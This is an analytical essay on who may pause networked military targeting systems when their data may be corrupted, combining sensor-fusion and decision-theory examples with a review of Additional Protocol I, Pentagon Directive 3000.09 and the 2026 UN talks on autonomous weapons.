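# Who can pause a connected military targeting system when its data may be compromised, and what delay costs

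## Connected targeting systems, bad data and the forms a pause can take

A sensor-to-decision system is a military network that gathers and combines data from radars, satellites, drones and other sensors, and presents or carries out decisions about targets. The US Air Force built an early one in the late 1950s, linking radars across North America to large computers that helped officers steer fighters towards approaching bombers. Warships and missile batteries have used smaller systems of this kind for decades. Newer systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, take in many more kinds of data and use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out and rank possible targets.

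Armed forces mostly want speed from such a network. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command collected far more information than its analysts could process. The same article includes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces fighting Iran used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes. The figure does not show how many of those targets were based on sound data.

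Data are compromised when nobody can rely on them because an enemy attacked them, a fault corrupted them, someone misconfigured the equipment or they are out of date. The remedy is a pause, meaning any order or automatic action that stops an engagement, a mode of operation, a data feed or a whole network, with the option of resuming. Different people may hold the power to order an attack (engagement authority), to order a pause (stop authority), and to declare the data sound and resume (restart authority). The cost of delay is the expected harm when a justified action comes late or never. A false pause, which someone orders although the data were sound, brings that expected harm without any benefit.

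### From one detection to a weapon

A radar sends out a pulse, receives an echo and records a detection, which consists mainly of a range, a bearing and a time. Software links successive detections that could come from one moving object into a track, the system's record of that object's position, movement and presumed identity. It also matches and merges reports of the same object from other sensors, a process called data fusion. To identify the object, the system may send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code, and compare the track with flight plans, known routes and speeds. A missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because civilian aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fail to reply.

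Next, software ranks the tracks by the threat they seem to pose and recommends a weapon for each. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes how AI has moved from single weapons into this stage of targeting, at every level of command. One of its cases is Gospel, an Israeli system that combines drone, satellite and other sensor data to help commanders choose targets quickly. If the system has a human in the loop, a person must then approve each attack, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Finally, the weapon receives the target's position or predicted path and heads for it.

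One bad input at the start can cause a position error that leads the system to misidentify an aircraft. If a radar's clock is two seconds slow, each report carries a time two seconds too early. The fusion software treats the report as older than it is and moves the aircraft's track forward to make up for a delay that never happened. At 250 metres per second, the track sits 500 metres ahead of the aircraft. That alone might not matter. But if a second aircraft is flying close by, the software may attach the first one's IFF answer to the wrong track and leave a friendly aircraft without one. The ranking step then moves the friendly aircraft's track up the list, and the officer who has to approve the attack sees it marked as a probable enemy, on a screen that no longer shows where the label came from.

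Ordinary data sharing can make the error worse. The battery passes its track to a neighbouring unit, whose software merges it with other data and sends it back. Unless both systems record where each report originated, the battery's system treats its own mistake as independent confirmation. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that small data errors can "cascade rapidly across integrated networks". She illustrates this with an imagined crisis in the western Pacific but does not estimate how often such cascades occur.

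A person at the approval step can catch an error only if it shows up in something they can check. American pilots who bomb a set of coordinates read the numbers back from the aircraft or the weapon itself. This catches typing errors, but if the controller sent the wrong coordinates, the readback will still match. A controller can judge where an unguided bomb will land by watching the aircraft's nose, but this doesn't work for a satellite-guided bomb, which flies to whatever coordinates the crew entered.

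*FM 3-01* (2020), the US Army's air and missile defence manual, lists compressed timelines, congested airspace and ambiguous air pictures as normal working conditions. When an air battle intensifies, it allows commanders to delegate engagement authority to the leaders of Avenger teams, small crews with vehicle-mounted short-range missiles. *FM 3-01.44* (2022), the Army's short-range air defence manual, also leaves engagement decisions to individual crews, who may be many miles from their headquarters. The people best placed to fire in time may therefore know least about the condition of the network that supplies their data.

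### Why data go bad

Hostile interference differs from every other cause because someone chooses when it happens and tries to hide it. Under *FM 3-01.44*, crews should expect that an attack on the network could hamper detection, identification or engagement. Trabucco and Larsen add that an adversary could corrupt the data an AI system depends on, which would make its recommendation wrong even if every sensor worked. One bad feed also gives anyone deciding on a pause a reason to distrust the others, because an enemy who reached one may have reached several.

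A fault, such as a failing receiver or a software error, is unintentional. Faults in different machines tend to occur separately, and engineers can often reproduce them. They also tend to leave traces, such as a sensor's readings differing from its neighbours' in the same way on every sweep.

When a system is configured wrongly, every component still passes its tests because each is working as configured. For example, map coordinates have meaning only relative to a datum, a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, and the same numbers on two different datums can mark points hundreds of metres apart. Two units can each read their own map correctly and still bomb the wrong place. Connected systems create many opportunities for this kind of mismatch. The US Army concedes in *FM 3-01* that its air defence command systems lack commonality and have separate interfaces, and that people must compensate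 by interpreting information that sometimes conflicts.

Stale data were correct when collected but no longer are. A frozen drone video feed looks just like live video of a quiet street, so operators watch the clock on the picture, which stops when the feed does. After two minutes, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second is 1.8 kilometres from its recorded position. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a handout for new officers, warns that satellite-guided bombs can be ineffective against moving tanks because nobody can update the coordinates after release. Entries in a database of buildings go out of date over months or years, and nothing on the screen stops to alert the operator.

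The cause of a data problem determines what a pause can achieve. A new image may show within seconds whether the data is out of date, but waiting an hour won't help with a wrong map datum unless someone uses the time to compare settings.

### How many sensors it takes

Fusion can correct some of these errors. Suppose three radars measure the range to an aircraft as 40.0, 40.2 and 55.0 kilometres, and the third is faulty. Averaging gives about 45.1, which is badly wrong. The median is 40.2, which the faulty reading barely affects. In general, if as many as f sensors may be faulty, a majority vote needs at least 2f + 1 sensors, so that the sound ones outnumber the faulty ones. That means three sensors to tolerate one fault and five to tolerate two.

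This count assumes that one trustworthy place collects the reports. A network of command posts may have no such place, so the posts have to reach the same picture by exchanging reports with each other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) showed that if the messages are unsigned and up to f posts may behave arbitrarily, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 posts. So three posts are too few if even one of them is faulty. Suppose A tells B that a track is hostile, but C tells B that A called it friendly. Either A gave two accounts or C misreported A, and B cannot tell which. A fourth post would give B another report of what A said, so B could go with the majority.

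Digital signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement, because C can no longer alter A's message without B noticing. A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the report is correct. A radar with a bad clock can still send wrong reports with valid signatures.

Counting sensors is a poor guide to reliability when they share a clock. Suppose the same three radars all get the time from one source, which runs two seconds slow. All three place the aircraft 500 metres too far forward, and because they agree closely, a vote confirms the error. Only the time source has failed, but f in the formula is three because all three radars report the wrong position. If a fourth radar with its own accurate clock joins in, it is outvoted three to one, and software that discards outliers will throw away the only correct report.

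Agreement among three sensors is weak evidence until someone can list what the three have in common. If each of three radars is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority is wrong at most about 0.7 per cent of the time. With five radars, the figure drops to about 0.1 per cent. If the radars also share a clock that is bad 1 per cent of the time, and a bad clock makes them all wrong, the figures rise to about 1.7 per cent for three radars and 1.1 per cent for five. Adding more radars on that clock cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent. Shared maps, software and communications links also create a minimum error rate that adding sensors cannot reduce.

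### Pauses from narrow to wide

Armed forces already have many ways to stop, whether or not the law requires them to suspend an attack. These methods differ in how much they stop and who normally gives the order.

| Pause | What it stops | Who normally orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | One attack | The attack controller, an observer or the aircrew |
| Cease engagement or hold fire | Fire at one target, or a unit's fire altogether | The commander or controller directing the battery or ship |
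| Tighter weapons control status | Fire at whole classes of track | The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated power |
| Automatic to manual | The software's ability to start an engagement by itself | The ship's captain or the battery crew, within standing orders |
| Exclusion of a feed | One source's contribution to the picture | The officers who manage tracks and data links |
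| Disconnection of a network | Data exchange with other units | The network's defenders, or the unit's own commander |
| Withdrawal of permission to operate | Lawful use of the system within the force | The authorising official, who accepts its security risk |

The abort is the narrowest form of pause and the most widely held, as more people may stop an attack than may approve one. In close air support, where aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, a specially qualified controller on the ground or in another aircraft clears each attack on behalf of the ground commander. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) excludes ordinary forward observers, who direct artillery and report from the front, from that role. American forces likewise reserve control of the attack for the controller when a trained observer supplies the target data, but either of them may call an abort at any time to prevent friendly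 fire or protect the aircraft. According to a practitioner's summary on Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site and a weaker source than official procedure, any participant can stop the attack by saying "abort" three times.

The value of an abort call depends partly on whether an attack can go ahead without further word from the controller. Under what American forces call Type 1 and Type 2 control, the pilot must hear "cleared hot" for each attack, so the attack cannot go ahead without a working radio. Under Type 3 control, according to the U.S. Marine Corps handout, the controller gives a blanket clearance for several attacks within set limits and keeps the authority to abort throughout. If the radio fails, that clearance still stands. Type 3 is a fair parallel to a human on the loop, because in both cases stopping an attack depends on a message getting through in time. After release, there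 is very little time to send one, since bombs and missiles in close air support usually fly for less than thirty seconds. Some can shift their impact point in flight, but American procedure treats this as a last resort that the ground commander must approve beforehand.

Air defence units distinguish between two orders that sound alike. "Cease engagement" is an order to leave one target and prepare for another, while missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if the equipment allows it, to try to prevent missiles in flight from hitting. An officer who has just realised that the track is an airliner needs to order "hold fire".

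Weapons control status is a standing instruction. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. Moving from free to tight protects against a missing friendly label, like the lost IFF answer above, but not against a false hostile one. Weapons hold protects against both, except in self-defence. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as inherent in every weapons control procedure, so a crew may still fire at a false track heading straight for it. That right does not always extend to defending others, so a hold order can leave a neighbouring unit exposed to a real attack.

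Switching from automatic to manual slows the system down and brings in human judgement, but the human works from the same picture. If that picture is wrong and the crew has no other source, the switch provides little more than extra time. Excluding the bad feed addresses the cause, provided that somebody knows which feed is bad. In the shared-clock case, the obvious radar to exclude was the only good one.

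Cutting a network connection stops errors from spreading in either direction, but tracks that have already arrived stay on the local system until someone deletes them. A crew that already has engagement authority can keep firing after the link is cut, with less information than before, although the disconnection is easily mistaken for a ceasefire. Officers who disconnect a network because they distrust its data may therefore have to issue a separate order about weapons.

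### When a pause pays

Deciding whether to pause means comparing two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the data are wrong, W the loss from a wrongful attack, D the loss from delay if the data are sound, and q the chance that a pause reveals an error if there is one.

If the attack goes ahead at once, the expected loss is pW. If the commander pauses, there are two ways to lose. The data may be wrong and the pause may fail to reveal it, so that the wrongful attack happens anyway, which contributes p(1 − q)W. Or the data may be sound and the delay does its harm, which contributes (1 − p)D. Pausing is better when

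pW > p(1 − q)W + (1 − p)D,

which simplifies to pqW > (1 − p)D, and then to

p > D / (D + qW).

If D is 10 and W is 90, in any unit of harm, a pause that always exposes the error (q = 1) is worthwhile once the chance of bad data exceeds 0.10. If the pause exposes the error half the time, the threshold rises to 0.18. If it does so one time in ten, the data must be more likely wrong than right, at about 0.53, and a pause that can never expose the error only adds delay.

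The rule explains why more people can safely be allowed to abort an attack than to approve one. In close air support, a mistaken abort usually means the aircraft has to make one more pass, so D is small and a slight suspicion is enough to justify aborting. When troops are about to be overrun, D is large, and the same suspicion might not be enough.

The formula also leaves out the harm done when bad data hide a real attacker somewhere else, because the only harm it counts from bad data is a wrongful attack. D must include the chance that the pause leads people to reject sound data. W and D are rarely known to within a factor of two, so the formula is better at showing which way a change moves the result than at settling a case.

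The length of the pause matters too, because q and D both grow with waiting. Suppose that checks find an existing error after ten seconds on average, with the same chance in each second, and that each second of delay causes a loss of 1 unit if the data are sound. With W at 90 and p at 0.2, the best pause lasts about eight seconds and reduces the expected loss by roughly 3.5 units. A twenty-second pause is worse than none, because checks would probably have found any error earlier, while the loss from delay keeps growing. If p is below 0.10, a pause of any length does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but wherever checking has diminishing returns, a pause needs a time limit as well as a trigger, and someone with restart authority who can end it.

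### Setting an automatic alarm

A person under fire has no good way to estimate p. Software can help by watching a feed for changes, such as gaps between the reported positions and those it predicted. A single large gap could be noise, so the usual method adds up evidence from successive reports and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. Raising that level reduces false alarms but slows detection.

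Statisticians study this trade-off under the name of quickest change detection. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

ln(mean number of reports between false alarms) / (information per report).

Information here means how strongly an average report, received after the data have gone bad, supports "bad" over "sound". It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. If a sensor's random error is normally distributed, an added steady error of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per report. At that rate, an alarm set to allow one false alarm in 10,000 reports needs about 18 reports to detect the change. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000,000 raises that to about 28.

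The quieter setting cuts false alarms a hundredfold but needs about ten more reports to detect an error. On a radar that turns once every four seconds, false alarms would go from one every eleven hours to one every six or seven weeks, and detection time would rise from about 74 seconds to about 110. An incoming missile can travel a long way in the extra 37 seconds. In a network with a hundred such feeds, the quieter setting would still produce a false alarm somewhere every eleven hours or so. Smaller errors take longer to detect. Halving the size of the error cuts the information per report to a quarter, which makes the delay four times as long. These estimates are optimistic, because the formula assumes that reports are independent of each other and that the designers know what kind of error to look for.

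### Pauses that an enemy provokes

Any rule for pausing gives an enemy something to exploit. An attacker who cannot corrupt the data might still make sound data look doubtful, which would lead the defenders to pause. Even a simple abort call can be exploited if an enemy can imitate it. Fighter Sweep notes that crews sometimes agree on a code in place of the plain word. A code helps keep outsiders from calling off the attack, but it also prevents a friendly soldier who never learned it from doing so.

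An enemy who provokes false alarms can do more than cause wasted pauses; he can in effect switch off the safeguard. Suppose that data are bad in 2 per cent of cases, and that an alarm goes off in 90 per cent of those cases and in 1 per cent of cases where the data are good. After an alarm, the probability that the data are bad is about 0.65, and with D at 10, W at 90 and q at 1 the commander should clearly pause. If the enemy provokes the alarm in 20 per cent of the cases where the data are good, that probability falls to about 0.08. This is below the threshold of 0.10, so the commander does better to ignore the alarm, including when it is right.

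The best reply, I think most air defenders would recognise, is to make the pause cheap.

If the commander can drop the doubtful feed and keep using other sensors, D might be 2, compared with 10 for stopping all fire. The threshold then falls to about 0.02, so excluding the feed is still worthwhile at a probability of 0.08. The safeguard keeps working despite the false alarms, and each false alarm gives the enemy a fifth of the benefit it did before.

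This depends on fallback sensors that do not share the suspect feed's clock, maps or software. It also depends on someone restoring each feed once it checks out, since otherwise the enemy could cut off the system's data one source at a time. Timing is the harder problem. In *FM 3-01.44*, the US Army expects adversaries to combine attacks on networks with physical attacks. An officer whose data suddenly becomes doubtful therefore has some reason to think a physical attack is coming, so the rule should use a value of D well above its average at that moment.

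## What existing rules say about stopping an attack

A commander who doubts the data cannot decide whether to pause by weighing losses alone, because the law of war forbids some attacks outright and requires people to break off others. The main duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. The treaty counts violence against an enemy as an attack whether it is offensive or defensive, so a battery firing at an approaching aircraft is legally carrying out an attack.

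### The duties to verify and to suspend

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does) or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The provision does not say who must do this, and lawyers generally take it to cover the pilot or gunner, who may be the first to notice that something is wrong, as well as planners and decision-makers.

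The United Kingdom took a narrower view when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends only to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On that reading, who has the duty depends on how the armed force has assigned that authority. A technician who finds a slow radar clock but has no authority to stop the attack does not breach Article 57(2)(b) when it goes ahead.

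The Protocol also contains two presumptions for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that it is not. Britain also qualified the presumption about persons, stating that it applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops.

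More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, which contains the duty to suspend an attack. They include Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties. Neither the United States nor Iran had ratified the Protocol when American forces attacked Iran with the help of AI.

Non-parties still have to follow customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duties to verify and to suspend as customary. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but for years its military lawyers denied that customary law contained a general presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from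 attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. At arms talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026, the delegate of Türkiye, another non-party, denied that accepting similar wording there meant recognising it as settled customary law, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

### Whether suspicion about the data is enough

"Becomes apparent" is a higher bar than suspicion, and bad data do not by themselves make a target unlawful. Suppose an alarm leaves a 65 per cent chance that a feed is bad, as in the earlier example, and that one in five targets chosen from a bad feed is civilian. The chance that this target is civilian because of bad data is then 13 per cent, which few lawyers would call apparent. Yet if D is 10, W is 90 and a pause would certainly expose the mistake, pausing is the better choice once the chance of a wrongful attack passes 10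 per cent. So an officer could do better by pausing well before Article 57(2)(b) required it.

The duty to verify fills much of this gap. Sari (2026) divides it into gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and singling out the specific person or object. Sari argues that because the duty concerns whatever the weapon will hit, it lasts until somebody or something has identified that target. Nobody can therefore fully meet this duty when switching on an autonomous weapon.

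If Sari is right, an officer who begins to suspect the data must judge its reliability again. An officer who learns that three radars share a doubtful clock can no longer rely on the fact that they agreed a minute ago, and must do whatever is feasible to check again. Pausing is feasible when there is time, so the officer may have to pause even if nobody has shown that the target is unlawful. This seems to me the better reading, because a duty to verify would mean little if it no longer applied when doubts arose.

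The law takes the consequences of delay into account through the word "feasible", which governments commonly take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If a suspected command post will still be there in an hour, sending a drone for another look is feasible. A ship's crew with a missile twenty seconds away may have no further check available, and they are then required to do less. The Protocol leaves the commander to judge how long a delay a given doubt justifies.

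These rules fit air defence poorly. The presumption in Article 52 applies when an attacker knows that an object is normally civilian but doubts how it is being used. With a radar track, the doubt is usually whether it is an airliner at all. The detailed duties in Article 57(2) mainly concern attacks that may harm civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which many lawyers consider slightly less demanding. A warship firing at an aircraft over open water may therefore fall outside the express duty to suspend, although other rules still forbid attacks on civilian aircraft.

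Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not cover friendly forces either. If an officer fears that a track marked hostile is an allied fighter, any duty to hold fire has to come from national rules or orders.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

American policy is more specific about stopping. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. Designers of both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

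This phrase does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon assumes that nobody has to approve each attack. The phrase does not guarantee a human on the loop either, because the directive treats weapons that an operator can override as only one type of autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats defended the vague wording in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgement changes with the environment. The vagueness makes the standard adaptable, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

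A more concrete clause requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, which amounts to an automatic pause. When jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

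However, the weapon uses its own data to check whether it is within those limits. If a false satellite signal puts a drone's calculated position three kilometres from its real one, the drone may be over a village outside its permitted area while every reading shows it inside. The clause would guard against this only if the designers had made data quality one of the limits, for instance by requiring two position sources that do not share a signal. The wording allows such a limit but does not require it.

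Stale data raise a different problem. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the article says it is unclear whether the swarm may then search for them one by one. The cautious answer is that the drones should stop or refer back to the operator, who selected a formation that no longer exists. But a manufacturer could describe the same search as completing the engagement within the permitted area.

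The Department of Defense also requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the data sources, and they would need such an audit to find out whether several sensors share a fault. The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. An operator may therefore be able to switch off automatic firing while leaving the radar on.

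The directive covers suspected failures more clearly than the Protocol does. Its definition of "failure" includes a perceived loss of function as well as an actual one, and its list of causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks. The definition also allows for the harm delay can do, because reducing failures means lowering their risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not require anyone to minimize that risk by never engaging a target.

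The directive mostly asks designers to make failures less likely and less harmful, but it doesn't require anyone to stop when they perceive a failure. Only its definition of an operator-supervised weapon links stopping to failure. The operator of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement after a failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before entry into service.

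Before development, the reviewers check that the design meets the requirement to end an engagement or consult the operator. Before fielding, they check that operators can deactivate the weapon's functions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Department of Defense also requires monitoring for changes in data inputs that could contribute to a failure. Of these measures, monitoring comes closest to a safeguard against compromised data, but someone must still decide what to do when a change is detected.

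The reviewers can keep a weapon out of service, but the directive gives them no express power to withdraw one already in use. A substantially modified weapon does, however, need a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only equipment as targets and defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels from attack. For bases and crewed vehicles and ships, this exemption covers only defense against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers.

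There is a reasonable case for exempting defensive weapons, because a ship facing twenty missiles may need to fire faster than people can approve each shot, and delay is very dangerous. But a supervisor with only seconds to act would also find it hard to notice false tracks. The review would have been a chance to examine that problem before an attack.

Weapons exempt from senior officials' review must still meet the design requirements, including the one on ending an engagement or consulting the operator. If the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need, the waiver removes only the senior officials' approval, and the rest of the policy, including the design requirements, still applies.

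### Software that only recommends targets

The directive covers only weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons that use software to track, identify and rank targets for an operator. It could therefore cover a ranking program that is part of a missile battery, but not the same program running on a headquarters network that sends recommendations to ten batteries. An error on the headquarters network could do more damage because it would reach all ten.

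A lawyer could argue that the network is part of the weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient, and a launcher without its own radar arguably needs the network to fire. The argument is much weaker for a battery that has its own radar, and weaker still for software like the Maven Smart System, which sends its recommendations to a staff. Just Security raises the related problem that the Pentagon's definitions focus on individual weapon systems, while autonomy may come to be spread across connected platforms.

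Broader commitments cover some of what the directive leaves out. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's AI, in combat and elsewhere. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration contains a similar safeguard for military AI generally, but it is not legally binding.

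Both commitments tie deactivation to unintended behaviour, so it is unclear whether they cover faults in the data. If a slow radar clock causes fusion software to misplace an aircraft, the software is still working as its designers intended. A sensible official would treat the error as a reason to switch the software off, but someone who wanted to keep it running could say that it had passed every test.

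### The overdue revision and the new command

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as part of a push to speed up the military use of AI. That period ended in September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since, so it is unknown whether a revision would change the clauses on ending engagements or deactivating functions.

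Just Security says the revision should explain how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, and how the directive applies to networked systems and AI agents. Either change could affect who has to stop an attack. A tighter definition of a target group would require the drones in the tank example to refer back to their operator sooner. Covering networks would extend the directive's deactivation rules to software that they probably don't cover now, though the Pentagon could equally use the revision to confirm that this software is excluded. These definitions were also part of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026.

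A separate reform might have created a command well placed to hold the authority to stop an attack. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that records the command's approved mission, which is to work with the forces and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October.

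Vincent does not report that the command has any power to halt a system. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate available authorities if Congress does not legislate, so the command could still receive that power later, perhaps with little public debate. It would be an odd choice for the role because it was set up to get drones into service quickly.

### The UN experts' text

States have discussed international rules on stopping autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft the elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be binding.

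The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons within international law. It says states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit their targets, area, duration and number of engagements. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

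Because of the "and/or" in the clause, a state could comply without giving anyone the authority to stop a weapon after launch. For example, a loitering munition that nobody could contact after launch would satisfy the clause if a timer disabled it after an hour. The timer would limit how long the munition could act on bad data, but an operator who discovered the error after five minutes could not stop it. The drafters had a practical reason to allow a timer alone, since a radio link may fail and an enemy may imitate a deactivation signal.

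At the Group's first session of 2026, in March, several states wanted binding language on human judgement and control, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records. By July, a paragraph in the draft also required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph and the detailed measures on human control.

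Some states objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair tried on 3 September to save the paragraph by clarifying what the words required. He had already dropped another paragraph, partly about manufacturing. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

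The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report still requires human control and judgement, and it specifies how people are to exercise them, as the chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier versions covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to pressure from certain states, including Russia and the United States.

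The loss of traceability from the text matters for pauses because, if nobody can trace a false target to its source, nobody knows which feed to exclude, and the only safe pause may be a much wider one. The loss of design matters because engineers have to build a stop control before the weapon reaches its crew. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on both points than the text, which American diplomats helped weaken.

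It is less clear whether the deactivation clause survived. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions it. Human Rights Watch would probably have objected to its removal, which is some reason to think a version survived, but it is uncertain whether that version kept the "and/or". The chain of command was still in the draft on 3 September, when Armenia's delegate welcomed it. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said the final text should not require constant direct control. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may act autonomously, including to protect itself, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand.

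The UN text and the American directive also classify weapons differently. On 4 September the chair recorded the understanding that a weapon's capabilities determine whether the text covers it, regardless of its purpose or primary function. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The Pentagon could treat a drone used this way as semi-autonomous, but on the chair's reading it would be an autonomous weapon because it can attack without approval.

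A network that can only recommend targets would probably fall outside the UN text as well. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so a network that could launch weapons by itself might count as part of one. But if a person must approve every attack and the software cannot bypass that step, the text contains no rule for stopping the software.

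### The November decision and the argument over binding rules

The experts' text went to a review conference of the convention, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, so it may never be legally binding.

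Support for binding rules had grown during the year. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 wanted binding rules in November. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Anews. That vote is weaker evidence of commitment, because a General Assembly resolution does not oblige its supporters to accept any particular treaty.

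The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding approach. Diplomats accuse Russia of deliberate obstruction but describe the American delegates as looking for a way to reach consensus, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

The ICRC says existing law needs specific additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To show how an object's status can change, it gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. A tank's status does not change in this way, so an old report that something is a tank is less dangerous than an old report that a bus is carrying troops. The restriction would reduce the harm from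 stale data even if nobody noticed the problem and ordered a pause. It would do little to protect an airliner that faulty data had labelled as a fighter, because fighters would still be permitted targets.

Austria argued after the September session that without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation of the law. According to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons using AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

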